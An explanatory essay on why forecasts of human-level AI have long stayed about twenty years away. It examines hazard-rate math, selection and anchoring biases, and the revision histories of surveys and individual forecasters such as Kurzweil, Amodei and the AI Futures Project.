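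The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. The writer Nassim Taleb, following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, attributes it to power-law lifetimes. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) shows that if lifetimes follow a power law with exponent c, the expected further life at age k is k/(c − 1). When c is 2, a book in print for forty years can expect another forty.

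Conversely, if the mean remaining wait is a fixed multiple a of the age, then m(t) = at, which has slope a. The equation from the previous section then becomes h(t)m(t) − 1 = a, so the hazard rate is (1 + a)/(at). A hazard rate proportional to 1/t belongs to a power law. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the same result in connection with how long signals from alien technology might last.

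Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the effect needs only uncertainty about the hazard rate and can appear even when the true rate is constant or rising, although people often assume that it requires things to become more robust as they age. This weakens the argument that the expected wait for human-level AI cannot grow while researchers are improving. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to time but the forecaster is very unsure how steeply, years without human-level AI can still lead them to conclude that the rate is tiny, and eventually the expected wait grows.

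The main objection to using the effect here is empirical. As Ord notes, tests have confirmed it for some categories of things and not for others. Researchers can test it for books by looking at how long many books stayed in print. The absence of human-level AI belongs to no category that they could test this way, and unlike a book's popularity, it is something that thousands of well-funded people are trying to end.

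### What people predict about everyday waits

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people adjust their predictions to the shape of the distribution. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum gave students a single figure, such as a man's present age or the money a film had taken so far, and asked them to predict the total. Other questions concerned the length of poems, the running times of films, the terms of members of Congress, the baking times of cakes and the reigns of pharaohs. The starting figures varied between students. The researchers compared the median answers with the best predictions from real data, assuming that each starting figure was equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the total.

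The best prediction takes a different form for each kind of distribution. Lifespans are close to a bell curve, so the best prediction for a young man is near the average, and for a very old man it is slightly more than his present age. Film takings follow a power law, so the best prediction is a constant multiple of the takings so far. For a pharaoh's reign, it is the time already served plus a roughly constant number of years. The students' median predictions mostly followed these patterns closely. The students overestimated how long pharaohs ruled, but still used the right kind of rule.

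The pharaohs' constant wait comes from assuming that we come upon the reign at a random point. Griffiths and Tenenbaum modelled the reigns with the same kind of gamma distribution as the two hidden stages in the table above, which gives a shrinking wait to someone who has been watching from the beginning. The random-point assumption multiplies this distribution by 1/T, where T is the reign's total length, and turns it into an exponential. A forecaster who has followed AI research since its founding has no reason to make that assumption.

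For a 2013 paper in Psychological Review, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable asked people how much longer they would expect various delays to last, given how long they had already waited. In several everyday settings, the longer people had waited, the longer they expected the remaining wait to be. McGuire and Kable used this to explain why people sometimes start waiting for a large reward and then give up. A child who leaves a marshmallow uneaten, hoping for a second one when the experimenter returns, may reasonably conclude after several minutes that the experimenter will be gone for a long time.

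In an earlier laboratory experiment, published in Cognition in 2012, McGuire and Kable controlled how long participants waited for a reward. Some participants experienced delays spread evenly up to a maximum, so the expected remaining wait shrank as time passed. Others experienced mostly short delays with a few very long ones, so the expected remaining wait grew. Participants could abandon a delayed reward at any time and move on. They learned the shape of the distribution from repeated experience, and those with evenly spread delays persisted longer.

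These results make it plausible that people can hold a prior of roughly the right shape without knowing the mathematics. But the close fit in the 2006 study is for group medians, which can be accurate even if each person remembers only a few cases. The students in that study had also encountered many films, cakes and old men, and the participants in the 2012 experiment had sat through many delays. Nobody has past waits for human-level AI to learn from, so a forecaster has to borrow the shape of the prior from some other kind of wait. That choice largely determines whether "twenty years" will shrink, hold or grow.

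## How selection, anchoring and motive can produce a constant number

A group can keep saying "twenty years" even if no member has a prior that justifies it. The number may depend on who speaks, on which figures people have in mind when they answer, or on what they stand to gain. These explanations differ most in their predictions of what one person will say ten years later.

### Who speaks, and when

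Predictions that AI will arrive soon are probably published more often than predictions that it will arrive late, according to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. People who expect AI in a decade worry about it more than people who expect it in a century, so they write about it more, and publishers are more interested in what they write. People also like to state views they think others don't hold, though this should favour very late dates as well as very early ones.

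This kind of selection can keep a crowd's horizon constant even if no member ever changes their predicted date. Suppose nine people each predict a different date, from 1980 to 2060 at ten-year intervals. Each speaks publicly only once their date is thirty years away or less, and stops when it passes.

| Year | Dates the public hears | Median wait in public | Median wait among all whose dates have not passed |
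|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1980, 1990, 2000 | 20 years | 50 years |
| 1980 | 1990, 2000, 2010 | 20 years | 45 years |
| 1990 | 2000, 2010, 2020 | 20 years | 40 years |
| 2000 | 2010, 2020, 2030 | 20 years | 35 years |
| 2010 | 2020, 2030, 2040 | 20 years | 30 years |

In this example, the median public prediction stays at twenty years for four decades, even though nobody changes their date. Someone who expects AI in 2010 says "thirty years" in 1980, "twenty" in 1990 and "ten" in 2000. If selection is the whole explanation, real forecasters should also keep their dates, and surveys that include people who haven't spoken publicly should find longer waits than public statements do. The gap between surveys and public statements narrows in this example only because nobody new joins with a date after 2060.

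The year that writers choose to discuss can also affect which predictions are recorded. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and someone collecting predictions will record their dates. The others will describe a 2050 without AI, so their dates will not be recorded. The median of the recorded dates is about 2025, although the median of all ten is 2050. If writers in every decade choose a year fifty years ahead, and expect AI at dates spread evenly over the hundred years after they write, the typical recorded prediction will always be about 25 years away.

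People who collect predictions can add a similar bias. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass for a human in conversation (the Turing test) before the end of 2029. The MIRI collection counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and left out Kapor's. It also included several predictions of 70 years from a group whose members had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", but it left out the last two answers. Anyone who repeated that question every decade and recorded the answers in the same way would always find predictions of 70 years, almost regardless of what the group believed. AI Impacts tried to remove such entries from its cleaned version of the collection.

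Real forecasters have replaced one another somewhat like those in the invented crowd. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, traces about 70% of the individual forecasts to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, so mostly other people supplied new dates when the first scientists' dates expired. But most of these people appear in the collection only once, so we can't tell from it whether they stuck to their original dates.

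Selection also starts before anyone makes a forecast. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the most optimistic researchers are more likely to choose AGI. If selection explains the 18-year gap since 2000 between the median forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers, most of the error is in the smaller group's forecasts. Suppose 5% of potential entrants to a field join it, and they expect AI twenty years sooner than the other 95%. The average forecast for everyone is then only one year earlier than the average for those who stayed out, but 19 years later than the average for those who joined.

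AI Impacts concedes that AGI researchers may simply know more. The tendency of optimists to enter the field makes forecasts earlier, but it doesn't keep the predicted date a constant number of years away. That would happen only if disappointed optimists left the field or stopped making forecasts as new ones arrived.

### Public statements and surveys

Selection should affect surveys less, because answering one takes little effort and people don't need a surprising view to take part. AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with public statements by similar kinds of people. Where a survey mixed several groups, the comparison figure from public statements is a range.

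| Survey | Median in comparable statements | Median in survey |
|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 |
| AGI-09 conference | 2033 | 2040 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2033–2062 | 2050 |
| Klein | 2030–2062 | 2050 |
| AI@50 conference | 2051–2062 | 2056 |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 |

Four of the comparisons have a single figure on each side. In three of them the survey date was later, by 11, 7 and 23 years, and in the fourth it was two years earlier, so the survey dates averaged about ten years later. The other three survey medians fell within the range of the statements, but two of those ranges are about thirty years wide and would have contained almost any plausible answer. AI Impacts describes the gap as "on the order of a decade" in its description of the dataset and as less than a decade in its discussion of publication bias.

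The evidence is thin because the largest difference depends on a few people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, and Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison. But the method may understate the gap, because survey respondents usually estimate the year in which AI becomes more likely than not, while someone speaking publicly may name a later year that happens to be under discussion.

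The 1972 poll of computer scientists supports the same conclusion. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, Kaj Sotala sorted the published predictions into the poll's broad categories and found that the polled scientists were still clearly more pessimistic than those who had published, though he treated this as a single data point.

Recent forecasts seem to show a wider gap, although nobody has matched these groups as AI Impacts did. In a collection of predictions made in 2025, the blogger jessicata found a significant cluster of people who expected very large effects from AI by 2030. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave AGI a 50% chance within three years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected it during the current US presidential term. The blogger warns that people who expect impressive AI soon are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

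Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, meaning a system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, said 2047. Because the experts left a 20% chance that it does not happen this century, the date at which they imply an even chance overall is later than 2050. Interpolating between their median of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065 puts it in the late 2050s.

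But a survey that anyone can join may attract the same people who make public predictions. In an open survey on AI progress in 2025, the median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* loosely describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional who expects such AI by 2040.

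Surveys by invitation avoid some of this. For the 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who tend to expect AI sooner, were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher invited. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's predicted date earlier.

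None of these gaps produces a constant horizon by itself. If public forecasts are always ten years earlier than private ones, for example, both will have the same trend. Selection keeps the public horizon constant only if the people who speak keep changing, as they do in the invented crowd.

### Round numbers, copies and wording

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen or thought of. Round numbers are obvious anchors for guesses about the distant future. Someone who expects AI in 2040 and rounds the wait to the nearest ten years will say "twenty years" every year from 2016 to 2024, and "ten" in 2026. With categories as coarse as those of the 1972 poll, where Sotala counted anything from 15 to 35 years as "twenty", the same answer could last two decades. Rounding can therefore make a fixed date look like a constant horizon for a while, but it cannot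 keep one person's answer at "twenty years" from 1965 to 2026.

Muehlhauser suggests a habit that could last longer. He conjectures that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive usually put it 10 to 50 years away. Ten years feels like the soonest reasonable guess if nobody can see a clear path, and more than 50 feels overconfident unless the forecaster has particular obstacles in mind. The midpoint of this range is 30 years and its geometric mean is about 22, close to the figures in Platt's law and the joke. Because both limits are counted from the present, the predicted date moves later as time passes. Judging a chart of past forecasts by eye, Muehlhauser thought the median date had moved about one year later per year while staying inside the range.

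He also proposed testing for a default guess by collecting old forecasts for intercontinental missiles, space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers. If people have such a default, their early forecasts should put all of these technologies a similar number of years away, however hard each turned out to be.

Copying can produce either a constant horizon or a fixed date, depending on what people copy. Muehlhauser had the impression that the hardware forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil had been widely known for years, and that they may have strongly influenced expert judgments from about 2000 to 2015. Both men gave calendar dates, and forecasters who borrowed those dates would have said "thirty years" in 2000 and "fifteen" in 2015, so copying dates works against a constant horizon. Copying also makes agreement weaker evidence, since ten people who took their date from Kurzweil add little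 to the evidence he provided.

The wording of a question can move the answer by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents to a 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which applied the same standard to every occupation, the date was 2116. Yet if machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

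The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the researchers do not know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about labour followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about a surgeon or priest may make full automation seem more remote than thinking about "tasks" does. In a reanalysis in *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, almost the same year as the 50% estimate from the question about tasks.

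For a third method, researchers estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for the direct question about tasks and 93 for the question about labour.

The wording of a survey question could also keep a horizon constant. Half of the respondents to the question about tasks gave probabilities for set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years after the survey. These anchors move forward each time the survey runs, so people who rely on them should give much the same horizon. Wording evidently has a large effect on the level of a forecast, but the combined estimate for machines doing every task still fell from 37 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023, under almost identical questions.

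### What forecasters stand to gain

The best-known explanation based on motive, reported by Armstrong and Sotala, is that a horizon of 15 to 25 years lets a researcher take credit for relevant work with no risk that the prediction will fail during their current career. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar suggestion in *Superintelligence*. He writes that twenty years is "near enough to be attention-grabbing and relevant" but leaves time for breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine, and that it may also be about as long as the typical forecaster has left to work. Carrigan (2023) quotes this passage with approval in *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change*.

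Part of Bostrom's argument is about evidence rather than motive. He says that technologies that will matter within five or ten years are mostly in limited use already, and that those that will reshape the world in less than fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. A forecaster who sees no prototype therefore has a reason to say "more than fifteen years", and can honestly repeat it every year until one appears, at which point the estimate should fall.

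The career motive is a conjecture, and the evidence gives it little support. If people placed AI just after their own retirement, older forecasters should give shorter horizons, but tests of the Maes–Garreau law found almost no effect of age. Researchers in the 2023 survey answered anonymously, so their reputations were not at risk, yet those who named a year for a 50% chance of machines doing every task still put it 17 years away. A forecaster may also still be working when a twenty-year prediction comes due, as Simon was at 69 in 1985, the year he had predicted.

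Other motives push in different directions.

| Motive | Effect on the stated date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of benefiting in person | Earlier | Weak, since age hardly matters |
| Wish for attention | Earlier | Indirect, from the gap between statements and surveys |
| Need for funding | Earlier, but after the money is due to run out | Anecdotes |
| Protecting a reputation | Later, ideally after retirement | Conjecture |
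| Fear of ridicule | Later, or no date at all | Experts' caution after 1973, which has other explanations |

Together, selection, anchoring and motive could keep the predicted number of years constant. Grants and careers last about as long in one decade as in the next, so a date near enough to interest a funder and far enough away to be safe for the forecaster will always be a similar number of years ahead.

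The most concrete stories about motive involve funding. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project for a programme with a planned budget of about a billion euros. The ten years passed without such a simulation. But this doesn't show that Markram chose the date to attract money, or that he would have lost the grant if he had given a later one. Researchers also have financial reasons to be cautious, since those who remember the AI winters may fear that the field would lose its funding after another round of failed promises.

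Fear of ridicule is just as hard to isolate. Muehlhauser attributes experts' silence after 1973 partly to the lesson they drew from the field's earlier overoptimism. A researcher who has learned that lesson and one who only fears looking foolish will both stay silent.

Even a proven motive would not show that a forecast is wrong. Suppose the head of an AI company has a 90% chance of announcing "human-level AI within ten years" if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false, because the announcement helps to raise money either way. Someone who thought the claim was 50% likely should raise that to about 53% after hearing the announcement, which is very weak evidence for the claim. A listener who lowers the probability below 50% must believe that the executive would be less likely to make the announcement if the claim were true than if it were false. Any data or arguments the executive offers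 are as good or bad as they would be coming from someone with nothing to gain.

### Underestimating the work

People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects have run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Armstrong and Sotala, citing research on it, note that managers are often good at estimating a project's length if they are not directly involved.

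If researchers always underestimated the wait for human-level AI by the same proportion, their estimates would shrink as it got closer. Suppose it is 60 years away and they always guess a third of the true wait. They say "twenty years" at the start, "ten" after 30 years and "five" after 45. The predicted date gets eight months later every year, but the predicted wait still shrinks. To keep saying "twenty years", researchers would have to discover new work as fast as they finish the old. That could happen if human-level AI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish such insights from "grind", meaning progress through labour and money, which people can predict fairly well.

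If the planning fallacy explains early forecasts, the people building AI should give earlier dates than onlookers. AGI researchers give earlier dates than other AI researchers, but selection for optimism would produce the same pattern, and AI Impacts lists the planning fallacy as one of several explanations it cannot distinguish with its data. The planning fallacy is harder to apply to the futurists in the same data, who were at least as optimistic as AGI researchers even though most of them were not building AI.

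Recent short-range forecasts have erred in both directions. Of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata checked, most overestimated progress. One forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year, but the best model had reached only about 37% by then. In contrast, the invited experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, newer results soon suggested that they were substantially underestimating progress.

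The panel's forecasts in spring 2026 also proved cautious. When the survey opened on April 20, AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Respondents to the open survey, who expected human-level AI by 2030, were about right on benchmarks for 2025 but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. A general tendency to underestimate the work cannot explain these mixed results. The direction of a group's errors seems to depend partly on how its members came to be in it.

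### Milestones that move

The horizon can also stay constant because people raise their standard for human-level AI each time machines improve. Someone who once thought that chess required general intelligence may decide, after a computer wins, that it required only calculation. That can be an honest correction, since the computer's victory shows that chess was a poor test, or a way to avoid admitting that a forecast came true.

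Definitions of human-level AI differ. In 2015 Muehlhauser suggested a standard under which a machine matches the median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training and at up to 10,000 times the human cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 standard requires AI to beat a worker at the 90th percentile at no more than five times the cost, though only in non-physical occupations. A forecaster could give a later date under the second standard without becoming more pessimistic. But the difference between the two standards doesn't show that either source changed its definition over time. The institute also helps keep its standard fixed by comparing AI with people as they performed in 2025, not with people whom later AI has made more productive.

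The broadest milestone has changed little since Simon's 1965 forecast, which already covered any work a man can do. The 2023 survey's question about tasks adds a cost condition and a higher standard of performance, but machines in 1985 did not meet even Simon's version, so redefinition does not explain why his forecast failed.

Predicted dates can move later even when the wording stays the same, as they did for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that the 2023 survey repeated from 2016. Respondents may have read the same wording more strictly in 2023. The survey kept each task whether or not its organisers thought AI could already do it, and anyone who gave a future date for a task that a machine had arguably completed must have had a higher standard in mind or been unaware of the result.

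Disputes over vague predictions show how much room there is for this. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. The blogger jessicata judged this false "in the relevant sense", which excluded a simple count of lines. A commenter replied that a count of lines was a natural reading of Amodei's words, while another reader linked to an assessment that the prediction failed by that measure even within Anthropic. The blogger thinks "AGI" is becoming a less useful term for the same reason, and prefers predictions about specific, observable results.

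## What repeated forecasts by the same people and panels show

A single forecast of "twenty years" might come from a careful prior, a habit or a sales pitch. When a forecaster predicts the same milestone several times, others can check whether the predicted date stayed the same, moved later or moved earlier. The forecaster's reasons show whether anything had happened to justify the change.

### How to test a series of forecasts

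A constant horizon implies a specific chance that AI will arrive soon. With a constant hazard rate and a median wait of twenty years, the chance is 3.4% within one year, 16% within five and 29% within ten. Someone who repeats "twenty years" but gives AI almost no chance in the next five does not have this prior. They already expected five years to pass without AI, so when that happens their median date should barely move and their horizon should shrink to about fifteen years. To justify saying "twenty" again, they would need other evidence that AI is further off than they thought.

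Testing whether a hazard rate of 5% a year was realistic requires forecasts of many technologies. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright assessed the list in 2002, fewer than half had arrived on time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. If each innovation had a mean wait of twenty years, about 81 should have arrived in those 33 years. Fewer than fifty implies a mean of at least 48 years, while the computing and communications forecasts fit a mean of twenty years almost exactly. Kahn and Wiener wrote "very likely" rather than "twenty years away", so their list is only a rough substitute for the collection of early technology forecasts that Muehlhauser proposed.

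If a coherent forecaster learns only that AI has not yet arrived, their predicted date can move later but not earlier, so moving it earlier requires other evidence. The probability of arrival by a fixed year gives a sharper test of coherence. If a forecaster gives probability p to AI by 2040, the squares of all the later changes in that probability should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), because the changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the final probability is either 0 or 1.

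Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and moves to 30%, 55%, 35% and 60%. The squared changes add up to 0.205, and the uncertainty left at 60% is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total is 0.445, compared with a starting uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One person's total can exceed the starting uncertainty because the period was eventful, but a group whose totals regularly exceed it is overreacting to news.

Time alone tests a short horizon quickly and a long one hardly at all.

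| Constant mean wait | Chance of ten years without the event | Years without the event that bring the chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.005% | 3 |
| 2.5 years | 1.8% | 7.5 |
| 5 years | 14% | 15 |
| 20 years | 61% | 60 |

Researchers could run the same tests more cleanly on a language model, because they can repeat a question without earlier replies affecting later ones. They would ask for the probability of human-level AI by several dates, then ask again in a new conversation, adding that the year is 2030, human-level AI has not arrived and nothing else has changed. Under Bayes' rule, the first set of answers determines what the second should be. If the model answers "twenty years" both times, but its near-term probability is too low to justify the unchanged estimate, it is probably repeating a pattern from its training text. Telling the model that the year is 1990 would be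 less informative, because its training text covers what happened afterwards.

### Fixed dates and yearly promises

Ray Kurzweil's books of 1999, 2005 and 2024 all give 2029 as the year machines will match human intelligence. His horizon has shrunk from 30 years to 24 to 5, whereas in the joke it stays the same. A date that never moves is coherent if the forecaster thinks earlier arrival almost impossible. Kurzweil's forecast roughly fits that condition, since he bases the date on when computing will become cheap enough. His bet with Kapor will settle the narrower question of whether a machine passes the Turing test by the end of 2029.

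At the end of 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast of human-level AI unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. If the distribution starts from the day of the post, its median is about 2027. It puts more than a third of the probability in the next fourteen years, and ruling those years out because human-level AI did not arrive moves the median to about 2030. In 2025 Legg gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. That is about two years earlier than the updated median, a modest change for a period that produced large language models. Part of the difference may come from the definition, because his recent forecasts concern a fairly undemanding AGI, one that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can.

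Elon Musk's forecasts of self-driving cars have repeatedly been too early. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he promised a drive across the United States, with nobody touching the controls, by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he expected a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and in January 2021 he was highly confident that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a person by the end of that year. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, but with few cars and an employee in the passenger seat.

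If Musk had held a constant mean wait of one year, the probability of ten years of disappointment would have been 0.005%. Even a little initial doubt should have changed his forecast long before then. Suppose that in 2015 he was 99% sure of a one-year mean and gave a 1% chance to a ten-year mean. After about five years, the two means would have been equally likely, and his expected wait would have grown to five and a half years. So by January 2021, a coherent forecaster with those starting beliefs would no longer have promised success that year.

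Critics similarly accuse Dario Amodei of always putting powerful AI two to three years away, but his statements and their dates only partly support this.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, podcast | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Possibly two or three years |
| October 2024, essay | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields | As early as 2026, perhaps much later |
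| January 2025, interview | AI better than almost all people at almost everything | Two or three years |
| March 2025, Anthropic's advice to the US government | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026, essay | Powerful AI | As little as one or two years |

The 2023 forecast was for a much lower standard, which chatbots have arguably met. The two essays use the same milestone, but Amodei's earliest plausible date moved from 2026 in the first to 2027 or 2028 in the second. Over the fifteen months between them, the lower end of his range behaved like a constant horizon. But an earliest plausible date is not a median, and both essays allow for a much longer wait. Even if Amodei had held a constant mean of two and a half years since August 2023, there would be a 26% chance that the milestone had not arrived by now, so the delay is not yet strong evidence against him.

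Anthropic's statement of March 2025 is easier to judge because it names a date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define the prediction precisely enough to test, and put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%. It also gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. The period Anthropic named has not yet ended.

### Surveys and panels

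The longest-running survey of AI researchers asks when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Year of 50% chance | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |

The forecast date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The researchers never showed a constant horizon, and waiting alone cannot explain either change. If the combined 2016 forecast had a steady hazard rate, six years without human-level AI should have moved its date to 2067, so keeping the date nearly fixed required some evidence that AI would arrive sooner.

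Part of any change could come from how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement. The date from the 2022 survey has also varied slightly, since *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) first gave it as 2059. A thirteen-year change is still large enough to interpret, although a one-year change would not be.

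The most obvious explanation for the large move is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 by OpenAI between the two surveys. But the sample also changed. AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical but invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two. The wider group gave similar answers about the risk of human extinction, which is mildly reassuring, but it could still have given different dates. Most respondents in 2023 had not taken part in 2022, so the series covers a profession rather than a fixed set of people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes results from a fourth survey, in 2024, as placing advanced AI "sooner than we thought".

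On the forecasting site Metaculus the fall was steeper. In 2020 its users expected AGI in about fifty years, but by December 2024 their median forecast was 2031, between six and seven years away, according to the review by 80,000 Hours. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so some of the change may reflect who joined. The site also has a separate question with a lower standard, "weakly general" AI, which users in December 2025 expected by October 2027. Quoting this as the Metaculus date for AGI makes the fall look larger than it was.

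*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters because a group's average can change when its membership does, even if nobody changes their mind. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, nearly avoids this problem because almost the same people answered twice. They first gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042 and 73% by 2100, and both probabilities were somewhat higher when they answered again in January 2023. Time without AGI should have lowered both slightly, so in this case some people must have become more optimistic about the speed of progress.

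The median expert on the newest large panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's, expected AGI in 2050 when asked in spring 2026. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had said 2047. Both dates were 24 years away when given, so at first glance the predicted date seems to have slipped by about a year per year.

The comparison fails because the two questions differ. The panel's 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Without that condition, the date by which the panel gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving is about 31 years away. The milestones also differ. The panel's AGI only has to do non-physical work and may cost more than a human worker, so it should arrive sooner than the machines in the 2023 survey. However, most panellists must also agree that it exists, which could take a while.

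The two groups also differ, since one consists of people who published at certain venues and the other is a selected panel of scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers. Within the 2023 survey, two ways of asking the same question gave dates 17 years apart. A match between two different surveys could therefore easily be a coincidence, and it gives almost no evidence about whether experts moved their dates between 2023 and 2026.

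The probabilities each forecast gives for different dates are more informative. Multiplying the panel's conditional figures by its 80% chance of AGI before 2100 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A forecaster with a constant median wait of 31 years would give about 25% by 2039, which is close to the panel's 20%. The panel's implied hazard rate is about 1.7% a year until 2039 and about 2.7% around the median date, so each year without AGI should at first push the median date back by seven or eight months. The 2023 survey is even closer to a constant wait. Its respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a constant median wait of 24 years implies 11%. Both forecasts combine many people's answers, and few individuals may hold such a prior. But a panel that gives these probabilities and keeps saying "about thirty years" need not be making a mistake.

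The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panellists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 that of a century, such as electricity, and 9 that of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters the institute could match across the two rounds, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Neither new members nor a moving deadline can explain the rise, because the same people answered and the target year stayed the same. The rise was small compared with individual changes, with 15% of participants raising their ratings by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by more than a point.

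### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The best-documented series of personal forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. The project's forecasters predict several milestones, and much of the criticism of their forecasts comes from confusing these milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets the same test for the company's researchers. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a somewhat higher standard than human-level AI.

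Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, set out his own and Kokotajlo's past forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026). The table gives their median dates for TED-AI or the nearest equivalent, and roughly how many years away each date was at the time of the forecast. The last row applies a later revision of about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
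|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (52) | |
| 2021 | 2029 (8) | 2060 (39) |
| 2022 | 2029 (7) | 2050 (28) |
| January 2024 | 2027 (3.5) | 2038 (14.5) |
| Around New Year 2025 | 2027 (2.5) | 2032 (7.5) |
| April 2025 | 2028 (3) | 2031 (6) |
| November 2025 | 2030 (4.5) | 2035 (9.5) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 (5) | January 2035 (9) |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 (3) | mid-2033 (7) |

Some of the early entries are approximate. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's 2070 from a 30% chance by 2040, and Lifland's own 2060 was for transformative AI. Still, neither man's forecasts stayed a roughly constant number of years away. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020, the year of GPT-3, although the 2030 date was for the "point of no return", not AGI. His median was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025. Lifland initially discounted short forecasts because he thought people interested in AI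 safety were biased towards them. He shortened his own forecast after he and others badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and again after GPT-4.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025. Several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast from 2027 to the 2030s, but they were comparing different statistics. In the AI 2027 scenario, 2027 was the single most likely year. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

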